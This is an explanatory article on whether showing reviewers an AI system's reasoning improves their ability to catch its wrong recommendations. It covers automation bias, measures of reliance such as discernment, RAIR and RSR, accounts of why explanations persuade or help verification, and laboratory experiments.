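# AI that advises and AI that decides: does showing reviewers the system's reasoning improve their disagreement and their decisions?

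## Advising, deciding and what counts as good disagreement

Public bodies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide individual cases. Often the system recommends an outcome and a person makes the decision, partly so that someone can catch the system's mistakes. Many designers also show that person the reasons for the recommendation, hoping to make mistakes easier to spot. Researchers have tested many times whether this works, and their findings depend a good deal on how they defined success.

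A benefits officer might open a housing claim and see only the word "reject" from the AI system. She can confirm the rejection or award the claim. Another version of the software also gives the reason, that household income exceeds the limit, and shows the two payslips it added together. If the second payslip is a duplicate of the first, an officer who sees this explanation has a fair chance of noticing, while an officer who sees only "reject" would have to work through the file to find the mistake. But the explanation might instead make the rejection look well founded, so that she confirms it when she would otherwise have checked the file.

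The officer here is the reviewer, who sees the recommendation and makes or confirms the decision. Visible reasoning is anything the software shows her as the basis for its recommendation. It works if she rejects wrong recommendations more often without rejecting more of the right ones. Whether she trusts the software more is a separate question, and so is whether she gets more claims right on average, since her average can improve while she catches fewer of the software's errors.

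### From advice to decision

The benefits office could give the same software several roles. The officer might assess each claim herself and consult the system only when she wants a second opinion. Or the system might recommend an outcome on every claim, and nothing would happen until she approved or rejected the recommendation. The office could go further and send the rejection letter on Friday unless she stops it. Or it could send the letter at once and have a person look at the claim only if the claimant appealed.

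An advisory system gives a recommendation that a person must adopt or reject before anything happens. This covers both the second opinion and the recommendation that needs approval. A decisive system's output takes effect without a person's approval, even if someone can reverse it later. The system is decisive under the Friday deadline and under appeal only. The two kinds of system differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. If the rule requires approval, a claim she never opens stays undecided, but under a veto the system's output takes effect. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't capture this difference, because people have a part in all of these arrangements.

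Engineers have classified arrangements like these for about half a century. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and described how the operator's role depends on the degree of automation. Later writers usually credit them with a ten-step scale, on which a computer that acts if the person approves sits one step below a computer that acts unless the person vetoes it in time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely taking over part of it. A later critic, writing in the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems*, objects that describing automation in levels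 assumes a zero-sum trade-off, in which more automation means less user control.

The warning about changed work is the part of this history most relevant to review. An officer who confirms recommendations all day has a different job from one who decides claims, even if her signature has the same legal force. When reviewers confirm nearly everything an advisory system recommends, the system is in effect making the decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) makes a related point about institutions whose rules assume that a person decides when a machine in fact directs the decision.

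### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information or one's own checking. It is older than modern AI (Laux and Ruschemeier note that the aviation literature documented it well), and it is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act mentions by name. It can lead a person to make a commission error, by following a wrong prompt without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, or an omission error, by missing a problem that the automated aid failed to flag. The officer who confirms the wrong "reject" makes a commission error. If the software also flags suspicious claims and she stops looking closely at unflagged ones, she risks an omission error.

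*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one of the founding experiments, which compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, *Automation*, gives the counts. In a simple flight simulation, 80 undergraduates each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

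On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other events, the aid gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or 65%. Only one student never followed a false direction, and 23% followed all six. On average, the students underestimated how often the aid's directions were correct, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

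Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it. The abstract of the published paper reports that the unaided students did better, which is true of the six events without a prompt. The aid itself was right on 88 events, so the students who had it scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments with which to correct it.

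These participants were students who also had a joystick task to attend to, and the commission errors have no comparison group because people who received no prompts could not follow a false one. Trained pilots did something similar, though. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, yet they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

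Such results may have causes other than laziness or blind faith. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single cause, and with it a favoured remedy such as more training, when several mechanisms may be at work. It is safer to use the word only for the outcome, that a person accepted a wrong recommendation, and to treat the cause as a separate question.

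### Kinds of visible reasoning

What the officer sees under the word "reject" could come from several quite different processes.

- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that weighed most, such as income or household size. In a simple scoring model the software can read these off the model's weights. For a more complex model, a common method alters the input piece by piece and records how far the output moves.
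- Similar cases come from a search through past claims for those nearest to the present one, by some measure of similarity, which the software then displays with their outcomes.
- Evidence is material from outside the model: the payslips, or the paragraph of the regulations that a search component retrieved. The officer can read it and form her own view of what it supports.
- A rationale is a written justification from a language model, a system that generates text. Developers usually get one by asking for it.
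- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. The model generates the answer with the trace already in its input, so the trace can shape the answer, which a rationale written afterwards cannot.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, and for one condition the researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations. Their prompt gave ChatGPT the verdict and asked it to explain, in less than 50 words, why the review was genuine or why it was deceptive. An explanation produced this way supports whichever verdict the prompt contains and need not show how anyone, or anything, reached it. Faithfulness is researchers' term for the degree to which stated reasons reflect what actually produced an output. Any kind of visible reasoning except raw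 evidence can be unfaithful, and readers see few signs of this in a fluent rationale.

People also use evidence and explanation differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tracked separately whether participants followed the AI's advice, used its explanations and used the underlying evidence. Participants who reported more willingness to rely on the system used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often. These are only correlations, and people who already doubt a system may well be more likely to check the evidence. Still, they are a reason not to group evidence, such as a payslip, with persuasive text under the single term "explanation".

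### Scoring agreement and disagreement

Suppose somebody has established the right answer to every claim the officer handled. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Any departure from the recommendation is an override, whether or not it was correct. A single figure for how well her acceptances track the system's correctness is discernment:

$$
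\text{discernment} = \frac{\text{right recommendations accepted}}{\text{all right recommendations}} - \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}
$$

An officer who accepts every correct recommendation and rejects every wrong one scores 100 points. An officer who accepts every recommendation, or decides by tossing a coin, scores zero.

A made-up example shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of good disagreement. Suppose the AI is right on 800 of 1,000 claims, and each claim has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. Reviewers who see only the recommendation accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, so they decide 78% of claims correctly. Reasoning that only persuades raises those acceptance rates to 97% and 85%. Accuracy rises to 80.6%, even though reviewers now reject 30 wrong recommendations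 instead of 60. With reasoning that helps them check, reviewers accept 92% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, so they reject 120 wrong recommendations and accuracy is 85.6%.

| Arrangement | Right recommendations accepted (of 800) | AI errors caught (of 200) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 720 | 60 | 780 | 20 points |
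| With persuasive reasons | 776 | 30 | 806 | 12 points |
| With reasons that help checking | 736 | 120 | 856 | 52 points |
| Decisive system, no reviewer | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 points |

Judged only by the number of correct decisions, the persuasive reasons worked, since reviewers made 806, up from 780 and more than the AI alone. But they also caught half as many errors. They gained by overriding fewer of the system's correct recommendations, and a system that makes the decisions itself would have none of those overridden.

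Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relationship. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are right and *A* for the share that reviewers accept. If reviewers cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all, their expected accuracy is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*. For any AI that beats chance, this rises in a straight line as acceptance rises, until at full acceptance it equals the AI's own accuracy. Discernment, *d*, adds a further term, which follows from the definitions:

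$$
\text{accuracy} = (1-p) + (2p-1)A + 2p(1-p)d
$$

In the example, persuasive reasons raise overall acceptance from 86% to 94.6%, which adds 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. The loss of discernment reduces that gain by 2.6 points, leaving the apparent benefit of 26 more correct decisions per thousand.

That benefit depends on the AI being right most of the time. Persuasive reasons improve decisions on 7% of the claims where the AI is right (97 minus 90) and spoil them on 15% of the claims where it is wrong (85 minus 70). If *p* is the share of claims the AI gets right, the two effects balance when 0.07*p* = 0.15(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 68%. Below that, persuasive reasons lower accuracy. With an AI that is right on 600 claims out of 1,000, reviewers get 642 right with persuasive reasons and 660 with the bare recommendation. The reasons that help reviewers check the AI raise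 accuracy however often it is right, because they improve both acceptance rates. An experiment that reports accuracy at a single level of AI performance, without those two rates, therefore gives little idea of how reviewers would do with a weaker system or harder cases.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the example, reviewers shown persuasive reasons leave 30 more AI errors uncorrected but make 56 fewer wrong overrides. If an uncorrected AI error is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a wrong override, showing persuasive reasons does net harm even when the AI is right 80% of the time.

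Acceptance alone is no better as a score. Schoeffer and colleagues take ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a reviewer who accepts exactly seven. That looks like well-judged caution, but depending on which seven she accepts, she ends up with anything from 40% to 100% of her decisions correct. They also imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is right 70% of the time. With one, reviewers accept 30% of recommendations and catch every AI error. With the other they accept 90% and catch none. (They use "over-reliance" for accepting a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. This is a statement about totals, and it can differ from a count of wrong recommendations accepted.)

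A reviewer improves on a decisive system only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In the example, 60 of 140 are correct with the bare recommendation, 30 of 54 with persuasive reasons and 120 of 184 with reasons that help checking. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer recommendations she can override and still improve on it. The results of Schoeffer and colleagues imply that if the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who overrides more than 40% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however good her judgment. If it is right 90% of the time, the limit is 20%. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the person's involvement raises accuracy above the AI's own. A stricter definition, also common, requires the person and AI together to do better than either alone, so testing for it also requires knowing how well the reviewer would have done unaided.

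Questionnaires about trust measure something different again, namely how much people say they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether the advice they followed was right.

### When reviewers judge first

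Discernment does not show whether a reviewer used the AI's recommendation. If the officer accepts a correct "reject", she may have weighed the recommendation, or she may have reached the same answer by herself and ignored it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explainable AI, describes this as the drawback of simple acceptance rates, which cannot separate judging the advice well from happening to agree with it. Many experimenters avoid this problem with what amounts to commit-first review, in which reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's and then make a final decision.

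The first judgement makes it possible to look at switching. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the outcomes that count, following a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. When the reviewer starts out wrong and the AI is right, she can switch or stubbornly stay. When she starts out right and the AI is wrong, she can hold her ground or give way. Two ratios follow, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

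$$
\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases in which she was first wrong and the AI is right}}
$$

$$
\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases in which she was first right and the AI is wrong}}
$$

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Suppose the officer judges each claim before seeing the AI's advice and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Of the 800 claims on which the AI is right, she is wrong at first on 240. If she switches to the AI's answer on 180 of these, her RAIR is 75%. Of the 200 claims on which the AI is wrong, she is right at first on 140. If she keeps her answer on 56 of these, her RSR is 40%, which means she follows the AI's wrong advice on the other 60%.

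Some cruder measures use the same data. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. For this officer it is 69%, which combines 180 good switches with 84 bad ones. Her final decisions in cases of initial disagreement are 62% accurate. That figure is more informative, but it still does not show whether she more often switches when she shouldn't or keeps her own answer when she should switch.

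The two ratios should be kept separate because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that used features, examples or both. Explanations with examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% relative to features alone (99% confidence interval) and lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% relative to no explanation (95% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide, with lower ends close to zero. Still, people became more willing to give up their first answer, including when it was right, as one would expect if the explanations were persuasive.

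The switching measures gain precision by leaving out cases where the first judgement and the recommendation agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases. For the officer, this removes 620 of 1,000 claims. In 60 of those, her first judgement and the AI's recommendation are both wrong, and these may be the claims where a claimant most needs the visible reasoning to reveal the mistake. A simple count of overreliance includes them if she confirms the wrong answer, but RSR does not.

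Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured it. Ten scored overreliance and underreliance from final decisions, ten took the approach behind RAIR and RSR, and two sorted every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22.

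In 20 of the 22 experiments in their review, the participants were novices, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI. Twenty of the experiments had people judge before they saw the advice, at least in part. In many workplaces people see the advice first, as when an officer opens a claim already marked "reject". Schoeffer and colleagues add that a first judgement can act as an anchor, making people reluctant to change it. A high RSR from such an experiment may therefore be partly due to anchoring, and an officer who never recorded a first answer might accept the AI's advice more readily.

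## Why seeing the reasons might help, and why it might not

If the software shows the benefits officer two payslips as its reason for recommending "reject", she might check the claim faster, trust the software more, or notice that it had no record of the job the claimant lost last week. Researchers have a theory about each of these possibilities, and two more about her incentives. All five could be partly true, but they predict different effects depending on whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so experiments can in principle distinguish them.

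### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their clearest example is an AI asked whether a maze has a path to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", a person can check the answer only by solving the maze herself, so she either trusts it or ignores it. If the AI also marks a path, she can quickly trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

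Now suppose the AI forecasts that a defendant will reoffend, and highlights his age and his three earlier arrests. The judge can confirm both facts, but doing so doesn't show whether the forecast is right, because the file can't establish whether he will reoffend. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom later defaults while the other repays. The same recommendation is right for one and wrong for the other, and no explanation drawn from the files could help a reviewer tell which. In tasks like these, even an ideal reviewer's discernment score would be well below 100 points.

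Many tasks fall between the maze and the forecast. Even in the maze, a marked path can prove that a route exists, but one that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route. The officer who spots a duplicate payslip has the same problem. The income figure is wrong, but the claimant may still be over the limit for some other reason, and the officer has to work through the claim to find out. If she overrides the software without doing that, she may be rejecting a right answer that came with a bad reason. An explanation can also be credible when the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that an AI misreads as positive. The AI highlights the praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible.

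They argue that for a single decision, the reviewer's ability to check an explanation matters more than the explanation's faithfulness. A path the AI drew after choosing its answer would be enough, as long as she can trace it.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests of AI explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five tests where it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the pair also did better than either alone when the AI gave a recommendation with a confidence score but no explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results had been published, and the sorting involved judgment. For instance, they counted written rationales as verifiable in a trivia task but not in one about long documents.

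In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking an AI's recommendation as a choice about effort. People can accept the recommendation, check it or work out the answer alone, and they tend to choose whichever gives the most benefit for the effort, often without noticing that they are choosing. An explanation doesn't change that choice if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a photographed meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much guesswork as estimating the total.

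One way to put this in symbols is to let *q* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *w* the time it takes to work through a claim, *v* the time it takes to check the explanation, and *L* the harm of a wrong decision, measured in minutes of work the officer would do to avoid it. Accepting costs her *qL* on average and working through the claim costs *w*. Checking costs *v* + *qw*, because when the check fails she still has to work through the claim. Checking is therefore her best option when

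$$
v < q(L-w) \quad \text{and} \quad v < (1-q)w
$$

Suppose the software is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer needs 20 minutes to work through a claim, and avoiding a wrong decision is worth 30 minutes to her. Accepting the recommendation loses her the equivalent of 6 minutes on average, so if she sees only the recommendation, she accepts it. If an explanation takes one minute to check, checking takes 5 minutes on average, including the time she spends working through claims when she finds an error, so she checks. If the explanation takes three minutes to check, the average is 7 minutes, and she still accepts without checking. If the software improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, accepting loses her 1.5 minutes on average and even the one-minute check takes 2, so she stops checking. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors.

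This version assumes that her checks are never wrong and that she knows the error rate, which real reviewers often don't know. Vasconcelos and colleagues made less exact predictions and tested them with mazes. Explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and people should accept fewer wrong answers when they are paid more for accuracy. It would count against the account if reviewers gained just as much from explanations they cannot check, or ignored easily checked ones when a lot is at stake.

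### Persuasion

An explanation may also make reviewers more likely to accept the system's verdict, even if they don't check the explanation. People who can give a detailed reason have often done the work, so it can be reasonable to treat a good reason as evidence. But a language model can write a fluent reason for either verdict.

A convincing reason is evidence for a recommendation only if right recommendations are more likely than wrong ones to come with convincing reasons. Suppose the officer believes the software is right 80% of the time, or odds of four to one. If she thinks a convincing reason is twice as likely when the software is right as when it is wrong, seeing one raises her odds to eight to one and her confidence to 89%. But if the software writes equally convincing reasons for everything, the true figure is still 80%, and she will accept more of both its right and its wrong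 recommendations.

On the persuasion account, reviewers respond more to the presence or style of an explanation than to its content. If so, explanations would lead them to accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, without making them better at telling which are right. Average accuracy can still rise if the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, so Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that some reported benefits of explanations may come from blind trust in the AI.

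*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this account well. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. Participants who saw the sources agree followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing the sources disagree didn't change their decisions, although the researchers had expected the display to help most in those cases. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they also led participants to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In ordinary life, two sources that agree are usually a better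 guide than two that don't, so participants may have relied on a sensible habit in a task where it couldn't help them.

The content of explanations does seem to matter in some cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. The players trusted explanations because of features such as quotations and surface similarity, although coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that the AI was correct, which looks like persuasion. But explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often, which fits the verification account better. The persuasion account would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if explanations regularly raised acceptance of right recommendations while lowering it for wrong ones.

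### Facts the AI lacks

A reviewer may also know things that are missing from the software's data. For example, the claimant might tell the officer that he lost his job last week. Economists call this private information, and on one account it is the only thing that lets a reviewer improve on the AI.

An explanation then helps by showing which facts the software used. If it lists last month's payslips, the officer can see the job loss is missing and override the recommendation. If it lists the dismissal letter, she knows the recommendation already allows for the job loss. If she sees only the word "reject", she has to guess whether the software knew about the job loss, and she may ignore it when it should change the decision or count it twice.

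McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give an example that shows how much seeing the reasons could help. A person sees a number *H* and a machine sees a number *M*, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad whenever the two add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person and the machine can each decide correctly 75% of the time on their own. A one-word recommendation from the machine raises the person's accuracy to 87.5%, provided she combines it properly with *H*. If she could see *M* itself, she would be right every time. This is the best case for visible reasoning, since it could give her the information that a one-word recommendation leaves out.

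People may not combine information well. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended their own judgment with an algorithm's in a way that increased their errors. They relied too much on the algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable.

Reviewers can also read too much into what the software shows. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that reveals a selection of features to a decision-maker. An officer who sees only income might conclude that nothing else in the file mattered. The best way to highlight features for people who draw such conclusions is more complicated, and it may confuse those who take the highlights at face value.

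In its pure form, the private-information account predicts that explanations help only reviewers who have relevant facts that the AI lacks. Those reviewers should override more of the recommendations that missed something important and fewer of those that didn't. Reviewers who see the same data as the AI should gain nothing, so an experiment that uses only such reviewers can't show the benefit. A fair test would give extra facts to only some reviewers. If both groups gained equally from the explanations, the account would be wrong about why explanations help.

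### The recommendation as a default

An officer may follow a recommendation even when she thinks it is probably wrong. If she pays a claim against the software's recommendation and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, she will have to explain herself. If the software had recommended paying, some of the blame could fall on the software.

McLaughlin and Spiess built their main model around this problem. Take a judge who must detain or release a defendant. Let $c_I$ be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear. A judge who cares only about these costs releases the defendant when she puts the probability of a bad outcome at or below

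$$
p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}
$$

Now add a personal penalty, $\Delta_{II}$, which she suffers if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the release goes badly. A similar penalty, $\Delta_I$, applies if she wrongly detains someone against a recommendation to release. Her threshold then depends on the recommendation:

$$
p^{\text{detain}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}, \qquad p^{\text{release}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}
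$$

If both ordinary costs are 1 and both penalties are 2, the threshold of 50% becomes 25% when the system recommends detention and 75% when it recommends release. Suppose the judge has weighed everything, including the recommendation, and puts the risk at 40%. Without the penalties she would release the defendant, but with them she detains him if the system recommended detention, so her own knowledge of the case is wasted. In the example with *H* and *M*, accuracy falls from 87.5% towards 75% as the two penalties grow, and at 75% she does no better than the machine alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

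The penalty could come from institutions, for example if doctors are judged more harshly in audits or malpractice suits when a bad outcome follows a departure from standard advice. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains and may use the recommendation as the point from which they count losses. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the penalty is (λ − 1) times the mistake's ordinary weight. For someone who weighs losses double, the penalty equals that ordinary weight.

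The model doesn't represent explanations separately, but we can use it to consider how they might work. An explanation could improve the judge's estimate of the risk without changing the penalty for error. A written case for detention might even increase the penalty, since it will be on file if she releases the defendant and someone later asks why. An obvious mistake in the explanation might reduce the penalty by giving her a defence. The penalty applies only to errors, so it has no effect when a reviewer is certain of the answer, as when she sees a marked path cross a wall. A judge who doubts a forecast of reoffending still risks the penalty if she rejects it.

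Researchers could test this by asking reviewers for a probability as well as a decision. If explanations improve the probabilities but reviewers still follow recommendations that their own estimates don't support, departing from a recommendation probably has some drawback for them. Researchers could also keep the information constant and change only whether it comes with a recommendation.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky. Judges there could already see an algorithm's risk level for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for those at low or moderate risk. Adding a recommendation to a risk level judges already use should change nothing if it only informs them, but should make them more lenient towards these defendants if it reduces their liability. Lenient decisions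 rose by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, a range that allows for judges who had not used the risk levels until the policy required it. Albright considers the results consistent with reduced liability, although judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial changed little throughout. Judges who were only learning from the algorithm would have had no reason to stop following it after the election.

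### Who should have the final say

The institution can also choose who decides. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask when an organisation should give the final decision to a person and when to an AI. Their main concern is that a person with a good AI to fall back on may put in less effort and "fall asleep at the wheel".

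In their model, the AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *E* and otherwise finds nothing. The person finds her own favourite option with a probability that depends on how hard she works. Her favourite is worth a fraction α of the best option to the organisation, and the organisation's best option is worth a fraction β of her favourite to her. If she has authority, she takes her favourite when she has found it and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion. If the AI has authority, the organisation uses her suggestion only when the AI has found nothing. Write $e_P$ for her chance of success when she has authority and $e_A$ for her chance when the AI has it. With the best option worth 1, the organisation can expect

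$$
V_{\text{person}} = E + e_P(\alpha - E), \qquad V_{\text{AI}} = E + e_A\,\alpha(1-E)
$$

Both expressions start with *E*, which is what the AI would deliver without her. The AI should decide if what she adds as its backup, $e_A\alpha(1-E)$, is at least as much as what she adds by deciding herself, $e_P(\alpha - E)$. With authority, she works at least as hard as she would as backup, because her effort affects the outcome more often. The organisation benefits from any extra effort, but her choices suit her better than they suit the organisation. Once *E* reaches α, the AI should decide no matter how hard she would work.

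This example uses the simple effort cost from Athey and colleagues' own illustration, with α at 0.9 and β at 0.5. If the AI succeeds half the time, the person working with it succeeds 75% of the time when she has authority and 50% when she doesn't. The organisation can expect a payoff of 0.80 if she decides and about 0.73 if the AI does. With no AI, it could expect 0.90, because she would work as hard as she could. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or no AI. My figures exaggerate this because they make her certain to succeed without an AI.

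The AI in the basic model never recommends a wrong option, so the model has no overreliance in the usual sense, but it can be extended to review. If reviewers work less as the AI improves, they should catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Explanations could reduce reviewers' effort further by making the AI look dependable, or increase it by making that effort more productive. The clearest test is to measure effort directly, for instance by counting the documents reviewers open. If reviewers work just as hard with a better AI, or when the AI has the final say, the account is wrong.

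A designer might also withhold advice in some cases. Athey and colleagues consider a weaker AI for every case. McLaughlin and Spiess instead consider a system that answers "don't know" when it is unsure and leaves the reviewer to use her own information. They prove that such a system can do at least as well as the better of the person alone and the machine alone, provided that "don't know" carries no penalty. However, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that participants accepted advice more readily the less often they received it (a correlation of −0.23 between frequency and acceptance). Tests of selective advice therefore have to allow for the possibility that rarer advice has more influence, even when it is wrong.

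### What each account predicts

Under most of these accounts, explanations can raise acceptance of correct recommendations, so wrong recommendations are a more revealing test. The first four rows of the table compare recommendations with and without reasons. The last row compares a more reliable AI with a less reliable one.

| Account | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Evidence against it |
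|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Acceptance holds steady or rises | Acceptance falls if the reasons make checking cheap | Reasons that reviewers can't check help just as much |
| Persuasion | Acceptance rises | Acceptance rises | Acceptance rises only for right recommendations |
| Private information | Fewer overrides based on facts the AI already used | More overrides where the AI lacked a relevant fact | Reviewers without extra facts gain just as much |
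| Recommendation as default | Acceptance stays higher than reviewers' own estimates justify | Acceptance stays high even when reviewers have doubts | Removing the recommendation but keeping the information changes nothing |
| Allocation of authority | Acceptance rises as effort falls | Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors | Reviewers work just as hard with a better AI |

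## Laboratory experiments with predictions, highlights and examples

Researchers can build several versions of the officer's screen, one with only the word "reject", one with a confidence score and one with highlighted payslips, and assign people to them at random. Any reliable difference in the decisions must come from the display. The best-known of these experiments predate 2025 and used small text classifiers or simulated AI, so they are an outdated guide to current systems. Experiments published in 2026 use similar explanations but examine more closely why people follow wrong advice and whether they want the explanation at all.

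### Highlighted words and written arguments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier studies for showing that explanations raised people's accuracy only when the AI was much better at the task than they were. In one of those studies, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow that AI more often would have looked like a success.

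Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and for the LSAT, it argued for the answer in a sentence or two.

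| Task | AI accuracy | People's accuracy alone, in a pilot | Wrong AI answers each person saw | Accuracy on those when the AI explained its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 87% | 8 of 50 | Fell |
| Book reviews | 84% | 85% | 8 of 50 | Rose by 5% |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 67% | 7 of 20 | Fell |

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations had no detectable benefit. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights. Given the size of the groups and the spread of individual scores, a benefit of more than about one percentage point from the highlights is unlikely.

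Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts, and these effects cancelled out in the averages. Book reviews were an exception, although 5% of eight wrong answers is less than half a review per person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on books and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn.

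The confidence score was also hard to improve on. On each set of reviews, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes among the 25 reviews where it was least confident. If a participant accepted its answers on the other 25 beer reviews and judged the doubtful ones alone, with the 82% accuracy of the unaided group, she would score 89%, the same as the people who saw confidence scores. This assumes that the doubtful reviews were no harder for people than the rest. The experiment shows that highlights add little to a good confidence score. They might add more for an officer who sees only the decision "reject".

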